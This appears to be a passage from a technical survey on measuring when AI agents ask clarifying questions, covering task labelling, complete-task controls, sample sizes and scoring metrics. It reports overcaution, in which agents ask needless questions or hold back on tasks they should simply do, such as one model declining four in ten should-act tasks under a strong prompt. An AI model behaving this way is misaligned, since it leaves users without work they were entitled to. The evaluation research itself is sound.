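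The label also depends on how the request is worded. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from the TheAgentCompany requests, 146 of the 233 candidates were labeled outcome-critical and 15 benign. When they replaced the details with vague phrases, 173 were labeled outcome-critical and 5 benign.

### One agent, several error rates

Suppose an agent works through 100 incomplete variants, of which 40 are outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 30 benign. It asks a question on 36 of the outcome-critical ones, 15 of the divergent ones and 3 of the benign ones. The evaluator still has to decide which classes call for a question.

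| Which variants need a question | Under-asking rate | Over-asking rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 46/100 = 46% | Undefined |
| All except the benign ones | 19/70 = 27% | 3/30 = 10% |
| Only the outcome-critical ones | 4/40 = 10% | 18/60 = 30% |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. By choosing different rules, a seller could accurately report an under-asking rate of 10% and a critic could report 46%. Under the first rule, the over-asking rate is undefined because every variant calls for a question, so the evaluator would have to add complete tasks to measure it.

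No published study appears to have rescored one set of runs under several rules, but Pu and colleagues give enough detail to do it for GPT-5.2 on the TheAgentCompany variants. It asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants, 73% on divergent ones and 58% on benign ones. Its under-asking rate is therefore about 29%, 26% or 26% under the three rules, and its over-asking rate is undefined, 58% or 68%. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives two different overall ask rates for this model on these tasks, 73% and 87%. The under-asking rate changes little between rules because GPT-5.2 asked almost as often when the detail didn't matter. The choice of rule affects that rate most for agents that ask mostly when the detail matters, like the invented one.

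Divergent tasks cause most of the difficulty. For these, comparing the time a question takes with the expected time lost by not asking is a better guide than any fixed rule. If an agent gets a divergent task wrong a third of the time, a 3-minute question is worth asking when a mistake wastes 60 minutes but not when it wastes 5. An evaluator who doesn't know the stakes can at least publish the ask rate for each class (90%, 50% and 10% in the example) and let readers apply their own rule.

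### Writing gaps that only a person can fill

Trinh and colleagues label individual gaps in the 300 tasks of their benchmark, HiL-Bench. Half the tasks involve software engineering and half involve database queries. Together they contain 1,131 blockers, which are specific gaps or contradictions that the agent must resolve before it can do the task correctly. In one database task, for example, the user wants a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. About 42% of the blockers are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

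Annotators with expertise in the field write the blockers into the request, the code or the database. Each blocker must meet seven criteria, and the researchers reject it if it fails any of them:

- **Realism:** it could plausibly come up in real work.
- **Criticality:** a solution that ignores it would be wrong or unusable, beyond what a little polish could fix.
- **Objectivity:** it has a single exact answer.
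- **Vast search space:** the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying out the options. A precise timeout in milliseconds qualifies. Three retries or port 8080 doesn't, because an experienced developer would guess it.
- **Independence:** the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
- **No contamination:** the answer appears nowhere the agent can look. For the coding tasks, the researchers even collapse the project's history of changes so that an agent can't find the answer there.
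- **Non-contrived:** it arises from the existing task and isn't a requirement that no reasonable engineer would think of.

Two automatic checks then test the whole task by having reference models attempt it. A task passes the necessity check if the models solve it at most 5% of the time when they can't ask questions. It passes the sufficiency check if at least one model, given all the answers, solves it about 90% of the time, a threshold Trinh and colleagues apply with some leniency. This second check addresses the weakness in the TheAgentCompany labels, since a task that is too hard should fail it. With all the answers, the best model solved 91% of the database tasks and 85% of the coding tasks.

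Neither check can establish that every blocker in a task is necessary. If an agent could guess each of a task's four blockers correctly 45% of the time, it would guess all four only 4% of the time (0.45⁴ ≈ 0.04), so the task would still pass. For individual blockers, the benchmark relies on five or six rounds of review by independent auditors. Trinh and colleagues don't report how often these auditors disagreed.

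The strict criteria make the labels unusually trustworthy, but they leave out many ordinary gaps. For example, HiL-Bench excludes an unstated port number that is probably 8080, even though an agent would have to weigh making that likely guess against interrupting the user. Every task also needs at least one question, so over-asking can only appear as irrelevant questions.

### Computing whether a fact matters

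For planning problems, a solver (a program that searches for the best plan) can replace both the trials and the human judgement. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to label the missing facts in Ask2Decide, a benchmark released in November 2026. Its 43 tasks include planning routes, scheduling machines and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, while an operator, who may be a person or a simulated user, knows facts that appear in neither. The benchmark has 235 of these missing facts.

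The method first scores every plan by its loss. The best plan has a loss of 0, a worse plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best (up to 1), and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. To value a hidden fact *h*, the solver compares the problem without *h* to the problem with *h* and looks for one plan that does tolerably in both. The regret of *h* is the larger of that plan's two losses, for the plan that makes this number smallest:

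Δ<sub>*h*</sub>(*S*) = min over *x* of max{ ℓ(*x*; θ<sub>*S*</sub>), ℓ(*x*; θ<sub>*S*∪{*h*}</sub>) }.

Here *x* is a plan, ℓ is its loss, *S* is the set of other hidden facts the agent already knows, and θ<sub>*S*</sub> is the problem with those facts included. If the regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not *h* is true, so asking about *h* cannot improve the decision.

In one task, where the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, the regrets of three hidden facts show how much the value of a question depends on what the agent has already learned.

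| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 1's deadline is well worth asking about at the start but hardly matters by the end, while the reverse is true of the limit on ride length. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above zero.

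The deadline for vehicle 2 is a "twin", a fact that has the same form as a relevant one but does not change the best plan. The benchmark contains 95 twins, which sound as important as the relevant facts. An agent that asks about everything will therefore learn both kinds equally often, while one that reasons about its plan should learn fewer twins.

People could easily get such labels wrong. In a task about blending sweets, the correct price of glucose syrup doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero once the agent knows the other facts. A person might still think the agent needs to know the price, because it lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The correct price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

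Four recent models did poorly on the benchmark. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. One of the four hardly asked anything. Before submitting a first plan, the other three learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This slight preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 larger tasks with exact labels, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

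The benchmark is harder than real life in one respect, because the simulated operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing. Without this rule, the agent could collect every fact at once and the twins would be useless as a test, but a real dispatcher would probably answer that question, and it would be a good one to ask. In other respects the simulated operator is fairly realistic. Tang and colleagues modelled it on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

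Regret also differs from the value of information because it measures the worst case regardless of its probability, so a far-fetched possibility can get the same regret as a likely one. The smallest regret among the relevant facts is 0.0032, or about a third of one percent of the plan's value, which would justify a 3-minute question only if the plan were worth a lot. The method also needs a task with a mathematical objective, which a request to tidy up a report doesn't have.

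### When people disagree about the label

For most requests, then, somebody has to make a judgement, and two people may judge differently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with 100 items that also applies to ambiguity labels. Suppose two people each label 90 tasks as complete and 10 as needing a question, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If both give every task the same label, kappa is undefined, so you can't tell from a set in which every task needs a question whether the labellers would agree on a mixed set.

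The available figures on how often labellers agree come from simpler material than agent tasks. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the researchers each labelled 80 search queries as clear or ambiguous. They disagreed on four, for a kappa of 0.875. All four were among the 20 clear queries that the researchers had picked for being hard, so the disagreement rate in that group was 20%. They agreed on all the clear queries picked at random, which made up half of the sample. Without those, kappa would fall to about 0.80. That is still high, but the labellers had also helped to design the categories.

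People agree less when the text itself is ambiguous. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), four people judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, using examples from a collection built around ambiguity. On the 50 examples that all four judged, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, was 0.65 for implication, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neither.

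Agreement between labellers can also mislead. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that people sometimes choose the same label for a sentence while understanding it differently. This could hide the ambiguity in an incomplete request. If one labeller reads "top customers" as those who spend the most and another as those who order most often, both may find the request clear and wrongly label an ambiguous task as one that needs no question. Evaluators can catch this by having labellers write down what they would deliver before they say whether they would ask.

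### Gaps the agent can fill by looking

Labellers also need to know what the agent can find out for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports on 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, which human annotators examined. In 56% of them, the user's first request left out requirements that later proved necessary. But of the useful requirements that users added later, the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% from the project or from earlier results and errors. Labelling all of those first requests as needing a question would therefore overstate how much the agents had to ask. The exact share is uncertain because the annotators knew what the user went on to request, which makes a requirement look easier to infer, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

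They then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, in which the user doesn't know the missing requirements either. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't noticed this, so asking about it would achieve nothing, and the agent has to read the logs instead.

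Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements that the agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. Eight leading models met all five on their first submission in 3% to 28% of tasks when given the user's partial request, compared with 61% to 83% when the request stated everything. Most of these tasks would probably count as outcome-critical in trials like those of Pu and colleagues. Yet the tasks count as complete, however little the request contains, because the files contain all the answers. Failed trials show that the agent lacked information, but not whether it should have asked for it or searched for it.

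Some gaps in a request can't be filled by asking the user or by searching the environment. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers told an agent to ask ten questions before writing a database query. On average, 4.8 of its questions matched an ambiguity that annotators had marked, 2.9 concerned something that wasn't critical, and 1.8 were unanswerable. It therefore helps to record whether the answer to each gap can be found from the user, in the environment or nowhere. Only gaps that the user can fill call for a question. An agent that neither asks nor looks when the answer is in the environment has made a mistake, but a prompt that encourages questions is the wrong remedy.

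### Labels that age

Whether an agent can fill a gap depends partly on how good the agent is. In Pu and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro results, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants without asking, whereas Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and every benign variant, which is the pattern the definitions would produce if its own runs had set the labels. Sonnet didn't need almost half of the details labelled critical, so an evaluator who used these labels would count it as under-asking on tasks it could do unaided.

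All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones can presumably infer more. A model that has seen the original bug report may also fill in a missing detail from memory, and the gap would then be classed as benign in a trial. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified, an older set of coding problems, because leading models had memorized many of them.

Evaluators can rerun the labelling trials, with questions switched off, for each new model. This gives a fairer under-asking rate for that model but makes models harder to compare, because each has its own set of tasks that need a question. A weak model would fail more trials, so more of its tasks would be labelled as needing one. For comparisons, it is better to keep one fixed set of labels, state which model produced them and when, and drop the variants that any of the compared models can reliably solve without asking.

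Blockers like those in HiL-Bench should remain useful tests for longer, since greater ability doesn't help a model find an arbitrary timeout that nobody wrote down. But 200 of the 300 tasks are public, and a model trained on their answers would no longer need to ask, which is one reason to keep the other 100 private.

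## Adding complete tasks as controls

An evaluator can measure over-asking only by adding complete tasks as controls. For a fair comparison, the controls must differ from the incomplete tasks only in having complete requests.

### What has to stay the same

The complete and incomplete versions of a task should have the same model, harness, files, tools and instructions, and the agent should have the same opportunity to ask in both. The instructions are the easiest part to get wrong. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran several experiments on the same bug reports, and only one of them can measure over-asking. In another, the prompt for the incomplete reports told agents that the user had hidden details and instructed them to ask for those details, while agents with the full reports could not ask. That design is reasonable for measuring how much the answers help, but a difference in ask rates between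 the two groups would reflect the prompt and not the agents' judgment.

The rule for what counts as a question must also be the same for complete and incomplete tasks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission, even if the agent continues without waiting for a reply. They don't count private reasoning, rhetorical questions or optional follow-ups unrelated to the task. Ideally, whoever applies the rule doesn't know which kind of task a run came from, because expectations can easily bias how they classify borderline sentences.

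### Ways to build the comparison

The most direct design gives the agent each task in a complete and an incomplete version, like the bicycle task with "predict count" and "predict value". That way, a difference in ask rates can't come from one group of tasks being harder. *AM-Bench* uses this design, with three complete runs for each incomplete one. Matching at least doubles the number of runs, and the agent must start each version with no memory of the other.

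Evaluators can do fewer runs by using each task once and leaving a random half complete. The two halves will differ somewhat by chance, so this design needs more tasks for the same precision. A mixed set also lets evaluators combine both kinds of error in one number, such as the "judgment accuracy" that Huang and colleagues use in *CLEAT*. This is the share of instructions on which the agent correctly chooses whether to ask or proceed.

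A third option is to collect requests as people wrote them and sort them afterwards. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, of which annotators had labelled 425 unambiguous and 575 ambiguous. Nobody edited these questions to create a gap, so they contain no traces of editing. However, clear and vague requests may also differ in subject or difficulty, and an agent that asks whenever a question is hard might seem good at spotting ambiguity. To avoid this problem, researchers can use AmbigQA's more specific rewrites of its ambiguous questions as matched controls. There are 2,460 rewrites for the 575 ambiguous questions in the sample.

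All three designs place the gap in the request. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. The versions differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools, so the benchmark also covers problems an agent can discover only after starting work.

An incomplete request can also serve as a control. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone, and every request in it leaves something out. The agent can infer some of the missing details from the user's history and has to ask for the rest. This catches agents that ask whenever a request looks vague. Those agents would do well on a benchmark where every request was either complete or missing details the agent can't infer. The twins in Ask2Decide, which are facts that sound important but don't change the best plan, serve the same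 purpose for individual questions.

### Bug reports, in full and in summary

Vijayvargiya and colleagues designed their detection experiment around SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had already removed the reports they found too vague, so the researchers assumed that the remaining ones were complete. GPT-4o wrote the incomplete versions, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent couldn't solve it. The agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and received either the full report or the summary at random. Their instructions contained one of three passages about asking:

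- **Neutral:** ask short, targeted questions if critical details are missing, and otherwise go ahead without unnecessary questions.
- **Moderate:** check carefully before starting, and skip questions only when absolutely sure that all the details are there.
- **Strong:** success depends on having every relevant detail, even minor ambiguities matter, and only complete certainty justifies not asking.

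The six models are from 2024 and 2025, so the results are now out of date. Each cell gives the over-asking rate followed by the under-asking rate.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
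| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

The moderate column shows why the complete reports were necessary. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama both asked about 91% of the summaries, so they would have looked equally good in a test that used only summaries. But Llama had started asking about almost everything, including 95% of the complete reports, while Sonnet asked about 24% of them.

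Controls also show the effect of changing the prompt. When the encouragement went from moderate to strong, Sonnet 3.5 asked no more often about the summaries but 12 percentage points more often about the complete reports, so the stronger prompt added only unnecessary questions. With Claude Sonnet 4, both error rates fell under the strong prompt. DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement increased, going from 69% of the summaries to 6%, for no obvious reason.

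### Shopping and household tasks

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* applied the half-complete design to newer models in WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The incomplete shopping requests include the type of product and the price limit but omit details such as colour and material. The incomplete household requests omit either the object or the destination, as in "put a mug somewhere".

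The paper compares several prompts. Under the baseline prompt, the agent may ask for clarification and states its confidence in each action. Under the proposed prompt, the agent also rates how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy, which can be used to calculate how often each agent asked on each kind of task. Each cell gives the ask rate on incomplete tasks, then on complete ones, so a good agent has a high first number and a low second one.

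| Model | Shopping, baseline | Shopping, with rating | Household, baseline | Household, with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% / 28% | 11% / 26% | 26% / 15% | 48% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 10% / 62% | 70% / 58% | 90% / 39% | 93% / 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% / 19% | 83% / 39% | 5% / 0% | 61% / 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% / 57% | 51% / 51% | 30% / 14% | 74% / 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% / 79% | 26% / 84% | 20% / 17% | 73% / 30% |

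On the household tasks, the rating clearly helped GPT-5.1, which asked more often on incomplete tasks and less often on complete ones. The rating hurt DeepSeek by raising its needless asking from 39% to 66%. It could add little on the incomplete tasks, because DeepSeek already asked on 90% of them.

On the shopping tasks, four of the five models asked much more often on the complete tasks than on the incomplete ones under the baseline prompt. An agent with no judgment would ask equally often on both, so this consistent reversal suggests a problem with the tasks. Perhaps the agents asked when they couldn't find a product with every requested detail, which is less likely to happen when the request has few details. The instructions also told agents to ask if a request had "multiple valid solutions", and even a complete shopping request may fit several products. Evaluators should read the agents'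 questions before treating the 62% and 79% as simple over-asking, and should do the same for any control that produces many questions.

### When the agent should act and when it should hold back

The pairs in AgentAbstain cover eight kinds of problem. Two of them are incomplete requests in the sense used here: a missing parameter, such as an instruction to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient, and an ambiguous action, such as "Clean up my Gmail". The rest include contradictory requirements, broken tools and risks that the agent discovers during the work. The agent can hold back by asking or by refusing.

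A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, such as sending the email, and a language model judges whether its final message asks, refuses or raises the problem. For tasks that only call for a report, only the language model's judgment counts. The agent passes a pair only if it acts on the complete version and holds back on the incomplete one. An agent that always acts or always asks passes no pairs, and one that decides at random passes at most a quarter.

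Liu and colleagues tested 17 models from several generations, the newest from the first half of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed nearly the same share of pairs, 59.5% and 59.4%, but failed in different ways. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that required action and 65.4% of those that required restraint, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better on restraint than on action. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the action tasks and 59.1% of the restraint tasks. Across all 17, the average share of pairs passed works out at 51% for missing parameters and 39% for ambiguous actions.

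Some of Opus's failures were plain over-asking. In one task that gave the order number, Opus asked for the customer's account ID before proceeding, although it didn't need the ID.

Liu and colleagues then added a passage on restraint to three models' instructions. The mild version allowed the agent to ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. The strong version listed checks to make before acting and forbade the agent to proceed if any failed. "Needless restraint" is the share of should-act tasks on which the agent asked, refused or raised a problem.

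| Model | Added instruction | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Pairs passed | Needless restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
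| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |

The strong instruction made Opus worse overall, because Opus then held back on four in ten tasks that it should simply have done. Gemini 3 Flash gained much more than it lost, because it had started out far too ready to act. Without the should-act tasks, the instruction would have looked like an improvement for all three models.

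Changing the harness affected the results about as much. When Kimi K2.5 moved from a harness called OpenClaw to OpenAI's, its score rose from 64.2% to 81.3% on tasks where it should act and from 52.1% to 58.1% on tasks where it should hold back. Opus 4.7 became more cautious when it moved from Anthropic's harness to OpenClaw. Its score fell from 76.1% to 69.5% when it should act and rose from 79.0% to 92.2% when it should hold back. The Opus runs also switched to a different provider's servers, which may explain some of that change. A company that tests complete tasks in one harness and incomplete tasks in another could therefore mistake a difference between harnesses for good judgment.

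These figures count refusals as well as questions, so none of them is strictly an over-asking rate. To measure only questions, an evaluator could use the pairs with missing parameters and those with ambiguous actions, and count refusals separately.

### Incomplete versions that are easy to spot

A control loses much of its value if the agent can tell the two versions apart without understanding what is missing. In the bug-report experiment, the summaries contain on average about 18% of the words in the full reports. GPT-4o also tended to remove code snippets and error messages, which vague reports by real users often contain. The standard prompt for a full report also includes the developers' discussion of the bug, labeled "additional hints", which the prompt for a summary leaves out. A program that asked a question whenever the report was short or the hints were absent would do very well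 on this test, but it would be useless with real users, who sometimes leave a crucial detail out of a long request and sometimes write short requests that are complete.

Such clues can only make an agent look better than it is. Llama and Qwen failed to tell the versions apart even though the test was easier than real work, which is solid evidence against them. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% accuracy under the strong prompt is weaker evidence in its favour, because the model may have relied partly on the summaries' odd lack of detail.

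Smaller edits leave fewer clues. AgentAbstain usually changes a single name, data field or tool, and the bicycle task swaps one word for another. But a small edit can still leave a visible scar. One AgentAbstain request reads "Find the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", where the sender's name has vanished and taken the grammar with it. (Gemini 3 Flash chose an email and forwarded it anyway.)

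Evaluators can check whether superficial features distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones by trying to separate them with a crude rule, such as request length or the presence of code. If the rule works much better than chance, they can add complete requests that are as short as the incomplete ones, and incomplete requests that are long and detailed about everything except the point that matters.

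### "Complete" tasks with real gaps

Controls can also fail because the tasks aren't actually complete. Coding benchmarks run hidden tests on the agent's work, and Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found that these tests often require details that the task never states. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, the bug report says that a date-selection widget should no longer crash when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the fix returns the exact text "0-0-0". An agent would have good reason to ask what the widget should return, but if this task were used as a control, that question would be counted as needless.

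Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare the tests with the task descriptions, and counted a task as faulty only if both models flagged it. This method flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, one of the sources of Pu and colleagues' collection. The method seems reliable. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, it caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When a language model loosened the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of the solutions that had previously failed passed.

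Gaps like these can make an agent appear to over-ask when it doesn't. Suppose an agent never asks a needless question and asks about 80% of real gaps. If 23% of the supposedly complete tasks have a gap, its measured over-asking rate will be 0.23 × 0.80 ≈ 18%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because many users wouldn't care what the date widget returns as long as it stops crashing, so a question about it would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on at most 10% of the full reports, so it can't have asked about many of these details.

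Newly written tasks can also be incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. The paper counted a prompt as incomplete if it omitted a requirement that most of the models that passed the official tests also skipped. By this measure, 29 of the 113 prompts (26%) were incomplete.

Aggarwal and Hu assembled 157 sound tasks from SWE-bench Verified to test their method, and their criteria would also work well for choosing controls. Three human annotators had found nothing wrong with the tests, at least 90% of the top submissions had solved the task, and the solutions differed from one another. If many agents reach acceptable results by different routes without asking anything, the request probably contains all the information they need. These criteria tend to select easy tasks, so the incomplete versions should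 be made from the same tasks. Otherwise, the agent may ask more about the incomplete tasks just because they are harder.

### Questions that come late

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns because they reasoned that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But a careful agent may read the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, questions came on average about halfway through the task, so a three-turn limit would probably have missed many of them.

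Counting questions only in the first few turns raises the measured under-asking rate and lowers the measured over-asking rate. Suppose an agent asks on 80% of incomplete tasks and 10% of complete ones, and on each kind of task half of its questions come after the third turn. An evaluator who stops counting after the third turn will report an under-asking rate of 60% instead of 20% and an over-asking rate of 5% instead of 10%, so the agent will appear far more reluctant to ask than it is. Counting questions over the whole run avoids this, and recording the turn of each question still shows which agents ask early.

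### How many controls are enough

An agent that over-asks can look faultless if the control group is small. If its true over-asking rate is *o*, the chance that it asks no questions on *n* complete tasks is (1 − *o*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 50 tasks, this chance is still 5% when *o* is 5.8%, so an agent that asks nothing on all 50 may have a true rate of nearly 6%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate when an agent asks no questions is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 complete tasks.

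The uncertainty is larger when the agent asks questions. If it asks on 5 of 50 complete tasks, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If it asks on 20 of 200, the interval still runs from 7% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% after a prompt change, an evaluator would need about 430 complete tasks under each prompt.

Few published results meet that standard. The household-task paper gave each agent 100 tasks, but its reported figures fit totals of between 45 and 96 usable runs, counting complete and incomplete tasks together. GPT-5.1's 3% comes from one question on 39 complete tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 12%. GLM-4.7's 23% comes from five questions on 22 complete tasks, with an interval from 10% to 43%. Even with 263 pairs, Liu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in each model's share of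 passed pairs at about 5.5 percentage points either way.

The same agent may also ask in one run and not in the next. Liu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with two models. GPT-5.5's result changed between runs on 10% of the should-act tasks and 16% of the others. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 23% and 37%. The overall share of pairs passed varied by at most 3.3 percentage points. Repeating runs helps show whether an agent handles a particular task reliably, but it is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because three runs on 50 tasks still cover only 50 requests.

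### The share of incomplete requests

Test sets usually contain far more incomplete requests than an agent may meet in use, and this changes how annoying the agent will be. With *p* for the share of incomplete requests, *u* for the under-asking rate and *o* for the over-asking rate, the share of asking runs in which the agent had no need to ask is

(1 − *p*)*o* / [*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*].

Take again the agent that asks on 80% of incomplete and 10% of complete requests, and give it 1,000 requests.

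| Incomplete requests | Runs with a needed question | Runs with a needless question | Needless share of asking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 27% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |

On a test set where half the tasks are incomplete, the agent seems to ask sensibly, because asking is needless in about one in nine of the runs where it asks. For a user who leaves something important out of one request in ten, asking is needless in more than half of the runs where the agent asks. On a test set with six incomplete variants for every complete task, the ratio in *AM-Bench*, the needless share would be 2%.

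Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *p* for agents in daily use. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous, but these were short factual questions, not tasks for an agent. More than half of the first requests in the 100 coding sessions had gaps, but the agent could have filled many of them itself. The share of requests that need a question is presumably lower, and it will vary between a developer who writes detailed tickets and a manager who types one line from a phone. A company can estimate *p* by labelling a random sample of its users' requests, then put that estimate and the measured error rates into the formula. This is better than copying the needless share from a benchmark.

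The formula can also give a target for the over-asking rate. Suppose one request in ten is incomplete, the agent asks on 80% of those, and the company wants questions to be needless in at most a quarter of the runs where the agent asks. The rate must then stay below 3%. To show that with 95% confidence, the agent would have to get through about 100 complete tasks without asking a question.

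## Scoring the runs

After an agent completes a mix of complete and incomplete tasks, the evaluator knows for each run whether the task needed a question, what the agent asked (if anything) and whether the result was correct. Papers usually condense these records into one or two scores. Every such score depends on how heavily needless questions are penalized relative to wrong guesses. Papers mostly leave this weighting unstated, and an agent can score well by exploiting it.

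### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent makes the right decision, asking when the label calls for a question and proceeding when it doesn't. With *p* for the share of incomplete tasks, *u* for the under-asking rate and *o* for the over-asking rate,

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

An agent that never asks gets an accuracy of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of requests that are incomplete. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder never asked and scored 50%. It would have scored 90% if only a tenth of the bug reports had been incomplete.

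Accuracy counts a needless question and a wrong guess as equally bad. In the rule for a single decision, asking a question causes a loss of *c* and guessing wrong causes a loss of *L*. A needless question is therefore worse than the right decision by *c*. On an incomplete task, even a perfect agent loses *c* by asking, so a wrong guess is worse than the right decision by *L* − *c*. These differences are equal only when *L* = 2*c*, so anyone who ranks agents by accuracy is assuming that a wrong guess is twice as bad as a question. If a question takes 3 minutes, that means a wrong guess leads to 6 minutes of rework, which seems far too little for most work people give to agents.

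Balanced accuracy, the average of 1 − *u* and 1 − *o*, gives 50% to an agent that never asks and to one that always asks, whatever the mix of tasks. But Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that it weights each error by how rare that kind of case is, so the relative weights change with the mix. In the terms used here, it assumes the arbitrary value *L* = *c*/*p*, or ten times *c* if a tenth of the tasks are incomplete.

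### Task-level precision and recall

Task-level precision is the share of asking runs in which the task needed a question. Recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asks, or 1 − *u*. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can get high precision by hardly ever asking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested a version of its prompt that required the agent to ask only if it rated the request's incompleteness at 0.75 or more out of 1. With that version, GPT-5.1 reached 99% precision on the household tasks but only 3.7% recall, which fits asking about one of 27 incomplete tasks. An agent can get perfect recall just as easily by always asking.

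F1 is meant to stop agents from scoring well by never asking or by always asking, but it works much better against never asking. On a set where half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67. With the standard threshold of 0.5, only one of the paper's five models, GLM-4.7, beat that score on the shopping tasks, with 0.76.

F1 leaves out the complete tasks on which the agent rightly proceeds. Ferrer shows that when two systems' errors do equal harm, F1 is higher for the one that flags more cases. Suppose two agents each make 20 wrong decisions on 50 complete and 50 incomplete tasks, so both are 80% accurate. One asks on 30 incomplete tasks and no complete ones, for an F1 of 0.75. The other asks on all 50 incomplete tasks and on 20 complete ones, for an F1 of 0.83.

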